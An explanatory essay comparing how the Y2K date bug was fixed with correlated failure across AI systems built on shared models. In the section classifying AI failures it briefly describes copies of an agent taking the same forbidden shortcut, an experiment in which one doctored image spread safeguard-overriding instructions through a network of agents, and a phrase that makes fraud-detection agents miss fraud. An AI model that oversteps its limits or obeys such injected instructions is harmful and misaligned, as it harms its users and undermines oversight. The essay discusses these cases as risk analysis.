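# What made Y2K solvable, and whether correlated AI failure shares those features

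## What are Y2K and correlated AI failure, and why compare them?

The Year 2000 problem (Y2K) was a defect in how many twentieth-century computer programs handled dates. Programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of the year, so "99" meant 1999, but "00" could mean either 1900 or 2000. During the 1990s, companies and governments around the world searched for the defect in payroll software, industrial controllers, lifts and credit card terminals, and repaired or replaced much of what they found. The Clinton administration thought that preparing the United States was probably "the single largest technology management challenge in history", according to Michigan Public (2024), a public radio network. At the rollover from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000, a few systems failed but daily life continued, and people still disagree about how much the repairs contributed to that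 outcome.

Artificial intelligence raises a related worry because many AI products run on a small number of models, and even models from rival developers have a good deal in common, so one fault could affect many products at once. Some writers on AI risk cite Y2K as a success worth repeating. Others reply that Y2K was an easier problem, mainly because it had a fixed date, engineers understood its cause, they could test their repairs, and nobody was trying to cause the failure.

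### The two-digit year

In 1999, a program that stores years as two digits correctly calculates the age of a child born in 1995 as 99 − 95 = 4. In 2000, the same code calculates 00 − 95 = −95. If the program also drops the minus sign, it gives the five-year-old's age as 95.

A very similar error occurred at the German Opera in Berlin. Its payroll software read 2000 as 1900, calculated the age of a person born in 1995 as 95, and denied the parents a government subsidy for families with children. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists the case among more than thirty reported failures. Martyn Thomas is a software engineer who led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years in the 1990s, so he knows the work firsthand but also has some stake in its reputation.

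A wrong subtraction did not always do visible harm. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, does the same subtraction for someone born in 1950, gets −50, and points out that it was hard to predict what a given system would do with that number. The system might keep running, since plenty of software doesn't really need dates. It might store the wrong number and corrupt a database, or it might stop altogether. Besides calculating ages, programs sort records by date and check whether things have expired. In "99", a medicine good until "00" looks as if it expired 99 years ago.

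The shortcut had been reasonable, because in the 1960s computer storage was very expensive and data was often kept on punched cards with 80 columns. Official standards then helped to entrench it. Loeb recounts that a US federal standard of 1968 and a national standard of 1971 both allowed two-digit years in data exchanged between organisations. Commenting on these standards in 1971, Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution", in what Loeb identifies as the first published warning of the problem. Few programmers expected their work to last long enough for the two-digit year to matter. Alan Greenspan, the central banker, had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s, and Thomas quotes him as telling Congress in 1998 that nobody had thought they would last more than a few years.

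This history explains why the bug was so widespread. Programmers in different firms and countries, who had never seen one another's code, had written the same assumption into their own programs.

Y2K projects had to look for a few related faults as well as two-digit years. The clocks in some personal computers could not go past 1999 and reset to 1 April 1980. Some programmers had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year (a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400), and others had used "99" to mark the last record in a file. Thomas ranks the two-digit year as the biggest of these problems.

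### How organisations repaired it

Thomas gives the standard shape of a Y2K project as inventory, evaluation, remediation and implementation, with asset management to follow.

Inventory meant listing every piece of software and equipment that might contain a date, which was harder than it sounds. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. When Thomas spoke to 60 departmental IT directors from a single large British group, none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, typically because staff had kept altered versions of programs in their own directories and then left.

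Evaluation meant working out which items on that list would fail and which mattered. The food company Kraft, for instance, tested 832 industrial controllers. Only about a tenth used dates, and 4% of those, or three or four controllers, had trouble with the year 2000.

The thorough way to then repair the systems was to expand every year to four digits in both programs and stored data, consistently across all systems that exchanged dates. A cheaper method, called windowing, left the data alone and added a rule for guessing the century. Under one such rule, years from 00 to 19 belong to the 2000s and years from 20 to 99 to the 1900s. The child born in "95" then has a birth year of 1995, the current year "00" becomes 2000, and the calculated age is 5. Connected systems must use the same window, and the problem returns when dates pass the end of it. Many companies bought a replacement system instead.

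Implementation meant putting the repaired or replaced systems into service. "Remediation" also came to mean the whole process of finding and repairing or replacing systems that would mishandle dates in 2000, and this wider sense is the useful one for comparing Y2K with AI.

The usual figure for the worldwide cost is $300 billion to $500 billion, which Thomas repeats but warns is "not well evidenced". He also reproduces firmer numbers from the market research firm IDC, by way of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which was set up in February 1999 under United Nations auspices with World Bank money. IDC estimated that in 1999 Americans spent $34 billion, Italians $2.5 billion and Venezuelans $100 million. These estimates cover a single year of work that took some organisations most of a decade, so they neither confirm nor refute the global total. The safe reading is that the world spent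 hundreds of billions of dollars, but the total isn't known more precisely.

### Why backups did not help

According to Thomas, Y2K differed from other software errors because it could make a great many unrelated systems fail at the same time. This is called correlated failure, in which several systems fail on the same occasion more often than they would if their failures were independent.

A little probability shows how much that matters. Suppose each of two systems fails on a given occasion with probability *p*. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability *p*². Now let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the two failures, where 0 means that they have no tendency to coincide and 1 means that they always do. Then

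P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The formula above follows from the definition of correlation. Each system scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it works. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both fail minus *p*², and each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation is the covariance divided by this variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

With *p* at 5% and no correlation, both systems fail together 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 occasions. With ρ at 0.5, this rises to 0.25% + 0.5 × 4.75%, which is about 2.6%, or once in 38, even though each system is as reliable as before. Once the main system has failed, the chance that the backup is down as well is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), which rises from 5% to more than 52%. With ρ at 1, the backup always fails when the main system does, so it adds no protection.

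Y2K came close to that extreme wherever the backup had the same design as the original. A 1999 advisory from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, quoted by Thomas, covered programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run production lines, building services and safety shutdowns. Engineers often install a spare for an important controller. "Redundancy is no help here", the center wrote, because the spare has a similar design and the date will affect it just as it affects the primary. A spare protects against a burnt-out component, since two components rarely burn out at the same time, but not against a date problem that affects both controllers at once.

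The center's example came three years before the rollover. Control software at an aluminium plant (the report places it at first in Western Australia and later in New Zealand) subtracted the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was 0. Because the program accepted only positive numbers, the plant shut down and its equipment was damaged. Operators at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the shutdown before their own system reached that calculation. They switched to manual control and saved millions of dollars.

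No signal had passed between the two plants' machinery. Correlated failure requires only that systems share a flaw and a trigger, so it can happen even when they aren't connected. People also feared that Y2K would cause cascades, in which one system's failure brings down the next.

### Three types of correlated AI failure

The same arithmetic applies to AI wherever many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems, which is called monoculture. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to cost. Most current AI products build on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to many uses. Only well-funded organisations can afford to train the best ones, so Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to underlie many AI agents (programs that act on their own towards a goal). They acknowledge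 that newcomers have recently produced strong models more cheaply, which would spread the dependence across more models.

"Correlated AI failure" covers events with quite different mechanisms, so a feature of Y2K may apply to some but not others. The three types below are a working classification made for this comparison, and the field has no standard one.

In a shared-model failure, many products fail together because they rely on the same model or provider. Hammond and colleagues suggest that a developer could issue a faulty update that cuts off the applications built on its model. Products can also keep running but make the same mistake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank-fraud detection system with five specialised agents, all adapted from the same base model. Fraudsters find a phrase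 that the base model misinterprets. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

A shared-error failure occurs when separately built models give the same wrong answer to the same input. For example, if a firm uses one developer's model to check the work of another's, and both learned the same misconception from the same web pages, the mistake will get through the check. Reid and colleagues give reasons to expect such failures: different base models often have similar architectures, overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning methods. Researchers have begun to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

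Joint action by copies means that many running copies of one AI agent act in the same harmful way, whether or not they are in contact. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a developer who has paid once to train an agent can run millions of instances of it. A thousand copies of a purchasing agent might each discover the same forbidden shortcut on the same afternoon without communicating. Contact can make the problem worse. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which one doctored image, introduced into a network of up to a million agents, triggered instructions that overrode the agents' safeguards and spread between them through ordinary exchanges.

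The categories overlap because copies of one agent necessarily share a model, so it helps to classify a failure by what goes wrong. It belongs with shared models if a service stops or a set of products returns bad answers, and with joint action if the copies themselves take action.

Y2K looks like a mixture of these types. Twin controllers with the same date routine resemble a shared-model failure. The wider problem was that programmers who didn't know each other had written the same assumption into separate programs, which is closer to a shared-error failure. Joint action by copies has no real counterpart in 1999, because a date field could not choose a course of action.

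### Who has made the comparison

Y2K has come up in discussions of AI risk for years, mostly in informal writing. An early example is *Can we know what to do about AI?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that introduced a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. The project was meant to test the objection that nobody can know so far in advance what to do about AI. Commenters raised Y2K among other historical cases, and one asked how big the threat had actually been.

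The fullest attempt to draw a lesson is another LessWrong post, *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*. Its author, who works on programming tools, had just watched Thomas's lecture and hoped that preventing a badly aligned general AI (one as capable as people in all areas, with aims its makers did not intend) would go more like Y2K than like the response to COVID-19. The post describes three of the four features. Y2K was "non-adversarial", meaning that a bank that sent its consultants home did not face a new variant of the bug the next month. It had a definite end date, and anyone could set a system's clock forward to see what inaction would bring.

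One commenter thought this last point must have been decisive, since any decision is easier when you can quickly and cheaply see what would otherwise happen. Another put more weight on the schedule, estimating that firms had about three years and that each system needed a few days or weeks of work at any point in that time. Someone replied by citing Thomas, who said that Deloitte had to hire an aircraft hangar to house its consultants for General Motors in Europe alone.

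All of this contrasts Y2K with a pandemic. The LessWrong post expresses a hope about AI, but neither its author nor the commenters check whether AI has the features they credit for the success with Y2K.

Later writers mostly use Y2K as a contrast. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, a newspaper column from late 2023, the political columnist Peggy Noonan urges readers to concentrate "as if this is Y2K, only real". The piece is a general warning about Silicon Valley and doesn't analyze why the date bug could be fixed.

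Blessing, who coordinated the BBC's Y2K work in the Americas, has more direct experience. *Every Day is Y2K*, a post on his consultancy's blog, discusses Mythos, an AI model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in a matter of weeks. He argues that such AI creates "a condition" rather than a fixed date like Y2K's, because each new model will find more flaws. This is a good point about deadlines, but it concerns AI that exposes weaknesses in ordinary software, not AI systems that fail together.

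*10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (Bryan, 2026), a short list on a personal blog, makes a point missing from the LessWrong list, that people understood what caused Y2K. Bryan writes that a senator could understand the fault and that the fix was known, though tedious. He also notes that Y2K had a deadline and "didn't argue back".

In a 2026 essay published by the Social Science Research Council, Loeb argues that the two risks build up in similar ways. People adopt a technology to save money, it spreads into power, finance and telecommunications, and even those who avoid it come to depend on it. Loeb's argument explains how people become exposed to the risks, but leaves open whether anyone could fix the resulting problems.

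Bryan's list comes closest to covering all four features, but he asserts them without argument and treats AI risk as a single problem. His claim that AI has no known fix is plausible when copies of an agent pursue a harmful course, but much weaker when one provider releases a faulty update, because engineers can often fix that by restoring the previous version.

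## Did the repair work prevent a Y2K disaster?

If the date bug was never dangerous, its fixed date and well-understood cause explain very little about how organisations solved it, because there was hardly a problem to solve. People who argue about this often treat three separate claims as one: that the bug was real, that repairing it prevented serious harm, and that the repairs were worth what they cost. Someone can accept that programs would have mishandled dates in 2000 and still think that most of the money was wasted, which is roughly the position of the best-known sceptic.

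### The sceptical case

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, was already writing newspaper articles against the Y2K effort in 1999. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) bases its case mainly on countries and firms that did little and came to no harm. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italian organisations repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Yet before midnight reached New York, it was obvious that Europe was fine.

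Small businesses also did better than expected. The United States had more than 23 million of them, and surveys suggested that many weren't ready. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, suggested afterwards that firms don't report problems they fix quickly. It noted that over 70% of companies surveyed before the rollover had already had Y2K glitches, and that the public had heard about almost none of them. Quiggin replies that this supports "fix on failure", the policy of waiting until a system fails and then fixing it. If firms could do that without anyone noticing, most had no need to search for the bug in advance.

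Quiggin also treats 1999 as a trial run. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur that year, as financial years and forward-looking calculations reached 2000. On that estimate, about twice as many would follow in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so he concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even if all repair work had stopped.

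That calculation is weaker than it looks. If failures are independent and the expected number for 1999 is three, there is a 5% chance of seeing none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so a count of zero is compatible with five or six critical failures in 2000. A chart in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) shows that Gartner also expected a separate spike in failures of embedded systems, the small computers inside machinery, at the rollover. And by 1999 many organisations had been repairing their software for years. The quiet of that year might justify stopping the repairs, but it can't show that the earlier work was unnecessary.

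Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, had reached a similar view by the time he finished *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson 1999), three weeks before the rollover. He describes British companies such as BT and Unilever spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing. Because both groups used similar equipment, he thought that they "could not both be right".

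Anderson sat on his university's Y2K committee. In July 1998, he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%, and the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20%. The university's 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges then listed their systems, which included office computers, hospital equipment and particle accelerators. He concluded that none of the faults they found would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. He judged that most of the preparation had been wasted.

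### Who repaired the late starters' systems?

Anderson's survey also contains some of the best evidence for the other side. Most of the faulty systems only needed someone to reset the date by hand, and some printed wrong dates that nobody used. But others, including all the affected major equipment, such as the magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed without software patches, which the manufacturers had delivered in time. Anderson sets these systems aside when he says that no remaining fault would have caused a catastrophe. His survey measures what the university's own search added after the suppliers had done their work, so it can't show what would have happened if the suppliers had done nothing.

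The comparison with Italy has the same problem. Italy did little, but much of the world did a great deal. The disaster forecasts described what would happen if nobody repaired anything, and no country experienced that. Thomas argues that work done elsewhere rescued the late starters, because suppliers had corrected their products and specialist firms had built tools for finding and fixing old code. The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, explains the outcomes in South Korea and Russia the same way, saying that companies rolled out patches worldwide, including to customers who hadn't prepared.

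The falling cost of repairs supports this reply. In 1996, repairing business mainframe software was estimated to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected a shortage of programmers to push that above $4 by 1998. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's final report (2000). Repairing a 300,000-line accounting program would have cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the 1996 price, but only $9,000 at three cents a line. Thomas gives the same figures in nearly the same words, so the two accounts amount to one source. The center also had an interest in presenting the international effort as a success.

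Late starters could also learn from earlier testing. At first, nobody knew which parts of a power station or a lift might contain a date-sensitive chip. The center reports that early testers found serious risks in only a small number of situations, so late starters could skip most of the search.

The Senate Special Committee adds some less impressive explanations. Many countries turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem without solving it. Some utilities switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty. Some countries also concealed failures. On the center's website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that people abroad were "simply embarrassed", according to *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*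 in the Deseret News. This concealment helps the defenders only a little, because a country can hide a small failure such as a botched payroll, but not a national blackout.

Quiggin anticipated the argument that Italy had "piggybacked" on American work and raised two objections. One is that the official account required organisations to check huge numbers of individual devices, which foreign software tools could not have done for Italy. This is a fair criticism of the official account, which greatly overestimated device failures. In late 1998 and early 1999, the projected failure rate for embedded chips was 2–3%, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. Thomas cites a British government estimate of 7 billion embedded systems worldwide, for which the earlier rates imply 140 to 210 million failures and the later one about 70,000. Much of the device checking found nothing because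 so few devices were faulty. In business software, though, programmers found and corrected thousands of date errors, and the cheap tools helped them do it.

Quiggin also asks why Australia should not have copied Italy, if piggybacking worked so well. Perhaps it should have, but the countries could not all have waited for each other, because somebody had to find the faults and pay for the first tools. His question is about Australia's share of the work, not what would have happened if nobody had done any.

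For some organisations, waiting would have been disastrous. In 1986, Anderson worked for a bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before the millennium, then 90-day deposits, and that current accounts would fail at the millennium itself. The bank went ahead anyway and later "had to spend a fortune" on the repair. Anderson knew from experience that large changes to such software can take years, so the bank couldn't have waited for the failure and fixed it over a weekend.

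Cases like this make it very likely that repairs prevented serious harm to particular organisations. It is much less certain that they prevented a national or global disaster. The center concedes that nobody will ever know the full extent of the threat, because people repaired the most critical systems. But the four features are worth examining even if the repairs only protected particular organisations, because those organisations still had a serious problem to solve.

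### Did low-spending countries really spend so little?

The United States spent nearly fourteen times as much on Y2K as Italy in 1999, but it also had far more computers. To allow for this, the center divided each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines, as a rough substitute for the number of digital systems. The results, which Thomas reproduces, were about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. By this measure, Italy still spent a substantial amount, about half as much as the United States.

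However, the 1999 figures alone probably understate the gap between American and Italian spending. According to the Senate Special Committee, IDC, the source of those figures, put total American spending at $134 billion, which is about four times the 1999 amount, or nearly $780 per line. If Italian organisations spent little before 1999, as their government's late start suggests, the ratio over the whole effort was closer to eight to one than two to one.

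The International Y2K Cooperation Center's index covers 50 countries, from Sweden at $318 per line to Bulgaria at $2. The center argues that the real range of spending was much narrower than critics thought, but Sweden still spent about 160 times as much per line as Bulgaria. It suggests that countries more dependent on computers spent proportionately more, that some costs were less visible than others, and that late starters paid less for the same work. The last reason can't explain much of this gap, because all the figures are for 1999, when the cheaper tools were already available.

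So the index is good evidence against the idea that Italy ignored Y2K, but Bulgaria remains a useful example for the sceptics. The index can't show whether the money prevented failures, because it doesn't measure what the money bought or how many systems failed.

### What failed after the rollover

Some systems failed despite the repairs. Thomas lists failures at an oil pumping station that supplied Istanbul and in wind-shear warning systems at six American airports, where staff rebooted the systems to restore them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago had trouble transferring $700,000 in tax payments and completed them a day late. Countries that sceptics cite for doing little had problems too. Italian courthouse computers got prisoners' dates wrong by 100 years, and about 900 families in South Korea lost their heating.

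These lists warrant some caution. Thomas relied largely on press reports and websites, and the Senate committee could not verify first-hand the reports it listed. The most alarming item, fifteen nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, came from a news page that is no longer online.

Some attempts at repair caused damage. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and it received little data for several days afterwards. An Australian utility installed a replacement system that could not issue accurate bills or collect direct debits. The company ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

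Most of these failures fit Quiggin's argument fairly well, because people noticed them at once and fixed them quickly, but the worst reported British case does not. Nine hospitals used a laboratory computer system called PathLAN, which had worked perfectly for a decade. From January 2000, it miscalculated the dates of birth of pregnant women having tests for Down's syndrome. Because the risk rises with the mother's age, the error gave more than 150 women wrong results. Some who should have been in the high-risk group were told that they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies were being born with the condition.

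Fix on failure works only if somebody notices the failure in time, but PathLAN kept running and its results looked normal. Quiggin would have exempted a few mission-critical systems that must respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer, but a laboratory that processes tests in batches doesn't obviously qualify. A better exemption would also cover systems whose errors are harmful and hard to notice.

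### Was it worth the money?

The Senate committee concluded that the spending was necessary because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 made the risks of inaction too serious. This judgement concerns what people could reasonably have believed at the time, and it comes from a committee that had spent nearly two years urging organisations to act. But the much lower estimate for chip failures arrived only in late 1999, and IDC's figures imply that Americans had done about three-quarters of their Y2K spending before 1999 began. Even if Quiggin is right that the evidence of early 1999 justified a cheaper strategy, switching then could have saved the United States at most about a quarter of its bill.

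Quiggin convincingly explains why organisations might have overspent. A manager who recommended fix on failure would get little credit for saving money but a lot of blame if something broke, and in the United States the company might also face a lawsuit. A manager who ordered a complete overhaul was safe, because if nothing broke, the overhaul would appear to have worked. National Academies interviews with US Air Force staff fit this explanation, with one interviewee recalling that "every effort under Y2K was done to lower risk". Thomas, who defends the repairs, also admits there was waste. Some suppliers forced customers into unnecessary upgrades by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

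None of this shows how much money was wasted, and whether the spending was proportionate is still an open question. In *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a RAND study for the White House science office, Mussington (2002) examined whether the American effort, which cost roughly $100 billion, was justified. The study drew on interviews, earlier literature and a workshop with people who had worked on the repairs. Its abstract notes the continuing debate over the spending but doesn't take a side. It concludes that the government should fund better data and models, because complex systems are becoming vulnerable faster than people are learning to understand them. In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, written 25 years after the rollover, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there was almost no peer-reviewed research on the costs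 and benefits.

Despite that uncertainty, people use Y2K to dismiss other warnings. Thomas objects to its use against climate science, and The Conversation gives vaccination as another example. People also argue that because experts predicted a computer disaster in 2000 and nothing happened, their predictions about AI deserve no more attention. This argument works only if the repairs prevented nothing serious. Showing that organisations overspent isn't enough, because wasting money on a real danger is a reason to spend it better, not to ignore the next one. Quiggin himself would have supported "a vigorous remediation effort for mission-critical systems".

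Italy's experience also doesn't show that waiting for AI problems to appear is safe. Italian firms could start late because they used many of the same products as everyone else, so a supplier's correction reached them too. A shared-model failure may be similar, since one provider can correct the model for all its customers. But in a shared-error failure, each developer has to correct its own model. And when many copies of an agent take a harmful action together, a later correction can stop them from repeating it but may not undo the damage.

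## How much did the fixed date matter, and does AI failure have one?

Large software projects often run late, and managers who fall behind usually ask for more time. Nobody could extend the Y2K deadline, because the rollover would come on 1 January 2000 whether or not the repairs were ready. That may partly explain why the repairs succeeded, and the lack of such a date for AI failures may be a reason to expect less from efforts to prevent them. However, programmers had known the Y2K date for decades before most firms acted, and many systems failed well before it arrived.

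### Planning backwards from the rollover

The White House's *6th Quarterly Report* lists the five phases of the US government's Y2K work: awareness, assessment, renovation (changing the code), validation (testing it) and implementation (putting it back into service). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, set a government-wide milestone for each phase by counting back from the rollover.

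By February 1998, OMB had decided that its first timetable was too relaxed. Agencies now had to finish changing code by September 1998 and finish testing it by January 1999, according to the government technology news site Route Fifty (*OMB moves up 2000 deadline*, 1998). They also had until January to check every connection to systems run by states and private companies. OMB's director, Franklin Raines, said agencies would need the extra time for unforeseen problems. The repaired systems were due back in service by March 1999, nine months before the rollover.

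Thomas reports that most companies also aimed to finish by December 1998, a year early. In Singapore, the national airline had renovated its critical systems by August 1998, and local banks had completed 89% of their internal testing of critical systems by the end of that year, according to Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999). These organisations did not need to negotiate a common timetable, because they were all planning back from the same date.

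Only a handful of federal agencies met the first milestone, which was to finish changing their code by 30 September 1998, according to officials cited in Route Fifty's *With one deadline missed, agencies scramble to finish date code repairs* (1998). Nextgov's *Coming up short on Y2K* (1998) describes the missed deadline as passing almost unnoticed, even by the government's critics.

Six months later, they had largely caught up. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, testified that 92% of mission-critical systems had met the March 1999 goal (GAO, 1999). This figure relies on the agencies' own reports and counts every critical system equally. The systems that missed the goal included some that people depended on heavily. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) mentions three that the Coast Guard used for search and rescue, and 23 of the 78 contractor systems that processed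 claims for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans.

Even the missed milestones were useful, because they showed senior officials which agencies were late while there was still time to intervene. According to the White House, OMB told the lagging agencies in June 1998 to submit monthly plans and report their progress against them. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, began attending monthly management meetings at the departments furthest behind. In September, Vice President Gore met the heads of several departments, including Defense and Energy.

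OMB could forgive an agency for missing a milestone, because the agency still had months to finish. The milestones were artificial, but officials could take them seriously because everyone knew that nobody could move the final deadline.

### The failures that came early

A program with the date bug did not have to wait for 2000. It could fail as soon as it handled a date in 2000, so a program that looked ahead by some period *L* would begin to fail at

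1 January 2000 − *L*

A terminal that checked the expiry dates of three-year bank cards could fail from January 1997, and a six-month sales forecast could fail from July 1999, because both had to handle dates in 2000. Because of these look-ahead failures, a single fixed date produced failures spread over more than a decade.

Thomas gives several examples of early failures. In the late 1980s, the British retailer Marks and Spencer is said to have rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900 and calculated that the meat was nearly 90 years old. An insurer sent out renewal notices for cover running from 1996 to 1900. Some failures did not involve the year 2000. In 1992, a 104-year-old American, Mary Bandar, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88".

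The card networks had the most expensive early warning. About 10% of Visa card readers could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Visa first asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards, which gave it more time, and set a deadline for fixing the readers. A year after that deadline, about 1.3 million outlets worldwide still could not process the cards, so Visa prepared to fine the banks every month until they complied.

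Despite that warning, card machines failed again in December 1999. Some new Racal Electronics terminals that HSBC supplied to British shops looked ahead four working days when they processed a sale. Once those four days extended into January, the terminals began rejecting valid cards. Thousands of retailers had trouble taking payments and claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. Even after years of public trouble with expiry dates, nobody had found this different look-ahead calculation in the newer equipment.

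The early failures still helped. Thomas believes that they, along with many speeches and articles by computing experts, gradually persuaded companies, regulators and governments to take the problem seriously. A rejected card was much more convincing than a prediction about 2000, and it did little damage. Organisations got these warnings because some programs handled dates further in the future than others. If every program had handled only the current date, the deadline would have been just as fixed, but almost nobody would have seen the bug cause a failure before 2000.

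### How Gartner expected the failures to spread

The consultancy Gartner published its fullest forecast of when failures would occur in the April 1999 edition of Route Fifty's Y2K column, *Beat the Clock*. It expected 25% of all failures in 1999, mostly in the second half, 55% in 2000 and 15% in 2001. It expected only about 10% in the two weeks after 1 January 2000.

The figures total 105% if the 10% is separate from the 55%, so the 10% for the two weeks must be part of the 55% for 2000. The total is then 95%, and the missing 5% could be failures before 1999. But a month later, Computerworld quoted another Gartner executive as saying that 25% of failures would happen before 2000, and 8% within two weeks of the rollover. Quiggin's version of the forecast puts 35% in 1999. The numbers are best read as rounded judgements, although every version puts most failures after 1999.

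Gartner's figures still imply that it expected failures to arrive about five times as fast at the rollover as before or after it, even though it expected 90% of them at other times. Ten per cent in two weeks is 5% a week, compared with roughly 1% a week in the second half of 1999 and 0.9% a week for the rest of 2000, if the other 45% expected that year were spread evenly over fifty weeks.

Gartner expected some failures before 2000, as forecasts began to reach into that year. It expected an increase in July 1999, when many organisations began a financial year and ran six-month forecasts. It expected another in October, because the federal government and a third of US companies began their financial years then, and because forecasts covering a single quarter were the most common kind. Lou Marcoccio, Gartner's research director for Y2K, complained that most contingency plans ignored these dates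 and concentrated too much on 1 January.

Days after the rollover, Gartner published a note explaining why so little seemed to have gone wrong, reprinted in CIOL's *Where have all the Y2K bugs gone?* (2000). It predicted further spikes in failures when companies ran their first daily, monthly and quarterly processing of the year, and again on leap day. Nobody has counted the failures well enough to check this forecast. Gartner also said that organisations would fix most failures without telling the public, which may well be true but makes the forecast almost impossible to refute. Gartner had a financial interest in the subject, because it sold advice on Y2K.

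Other evidence supports the general pattern more than the percentages. Most companies in the survey described earlier had Y2K glitches before the rollover, and the PathLAN laboratory system gave wrong results for some time after it without anyone noticing. Problems did peak at the rollover, but organisations that prepared only for midnight were prepared for only a small share of them.

### What the deadline cost

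When a project runs late and nobody can move its deadline, its managers have to spend more or do less. The federal government spent more on Y2K. Its estimate of the total cost rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, according to testimony in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) series. The last $1.2 billion of that increase came in three months, and agencies were asking for emergency funds in the final year.

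Other organisations did less, and often cut testing. Many companies decided to replace an old system instead of repairing it, then added new features to the replacement and fell behind schedule. Thomas says many of these projects reached the end of 1999 with their testing unfinished. The resulting systems failed later, and few people connected those failures with Y2K. The Australian utility that could no longer bill its customers had also rushed to install its replacement system. In the United States, a last-minute fix went wrong and delayed flights along the whole east coast.

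In early 1999, GAO advised agencies to finish acceptance testing, the final check before a system enters service, by September so they would have time to correct any defects. But it also warned that some replacement systems might not be ready to test until late in the year, according to the March edition of Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999).

Teams that met a milestone early risked having later changes undo their work. Gartner found that 6% of new commercial software releases were not ready for 2000, even though the versions they replaced were. Developers had tested the earlier releases thoroughly and then, as Marcoccio put it in Route Fifty, "taken their eyes off the ball".

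The shortage of time also made windowing attractive, because it was quicker than expanding every year to four digits. But each windowed repair replaced the shared deadline with a separate one, at the end of that program's window. According to Thomas, nobody knows how many of these programs are still running.

### Which AI failures have a date?

Some shared-model failures have a fixed date. A provider that retires a model normally announces the date in advance, and any product that still depends on the model that day will stop working. This is the closest thing in AI to the Y2K rollover, and the same planning method works. A company can list the products that use the model and count back from the retirement date to leave time for testing the replacement. The main difference is that the provider chose the date and can postpone it if too many customers aren't ready.

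Other shared-model failures come without such notice. Outages are unscheduled, and although a faulty update has a release date, the provider would not release it if it knew about the fault.

Failures caused by errors that AI models share are harder to date, because the trigger is usually a question or a document, which different users supply at different times. In Y2K, clocks gave every system the trigger, the year "00", at almost the same moment. Separately built models that share a misconception will give the same wrong answer whenever someone asks, but the failures may be scattered over months, and some may already have happened. While the error is unknown, there is no date to plan repairs around.

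A change with a known date could be an exception. If a country changes a tax rule on 1 January and several models have learned only the old rule, they will all give the same outdated advice from then on unless their developers correct them or connect them to current information. Developers can plan for this because they know both the date and the mistake.

Joint action by copies has no date known in advance. Its timing depends on what the agents can do, what they can access and which opportunities they come across. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability differ by decades, so they don't provide a deadline either.

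Governments can set deadlines by law, but they can also move them. In July 2026, the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, less than a week before many of them were due to apply. The original deadline resembled one of OMB's milestones, except that no rollover would follow it. Missing it would have broken the law but wouldn't have caused any system to fail, so legislators could move it when companies and regulators weren't ready. Visa's first deadline was similarly weak until the company threatened fines.

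### Encryption: a known weakness with an unknown date

Much of the world's encryption has a known weakness. Specialists know how to replace the vulnerable encryption, but nobody knows when the weakness will become dangerous. The replacement effort is therefore a useful test of how much a fixed date matters. It is an imperfect comparison with Y2K because spies and criminals are looking for ways to read encrypted data, whereas nobody was trying to cause Y2K.

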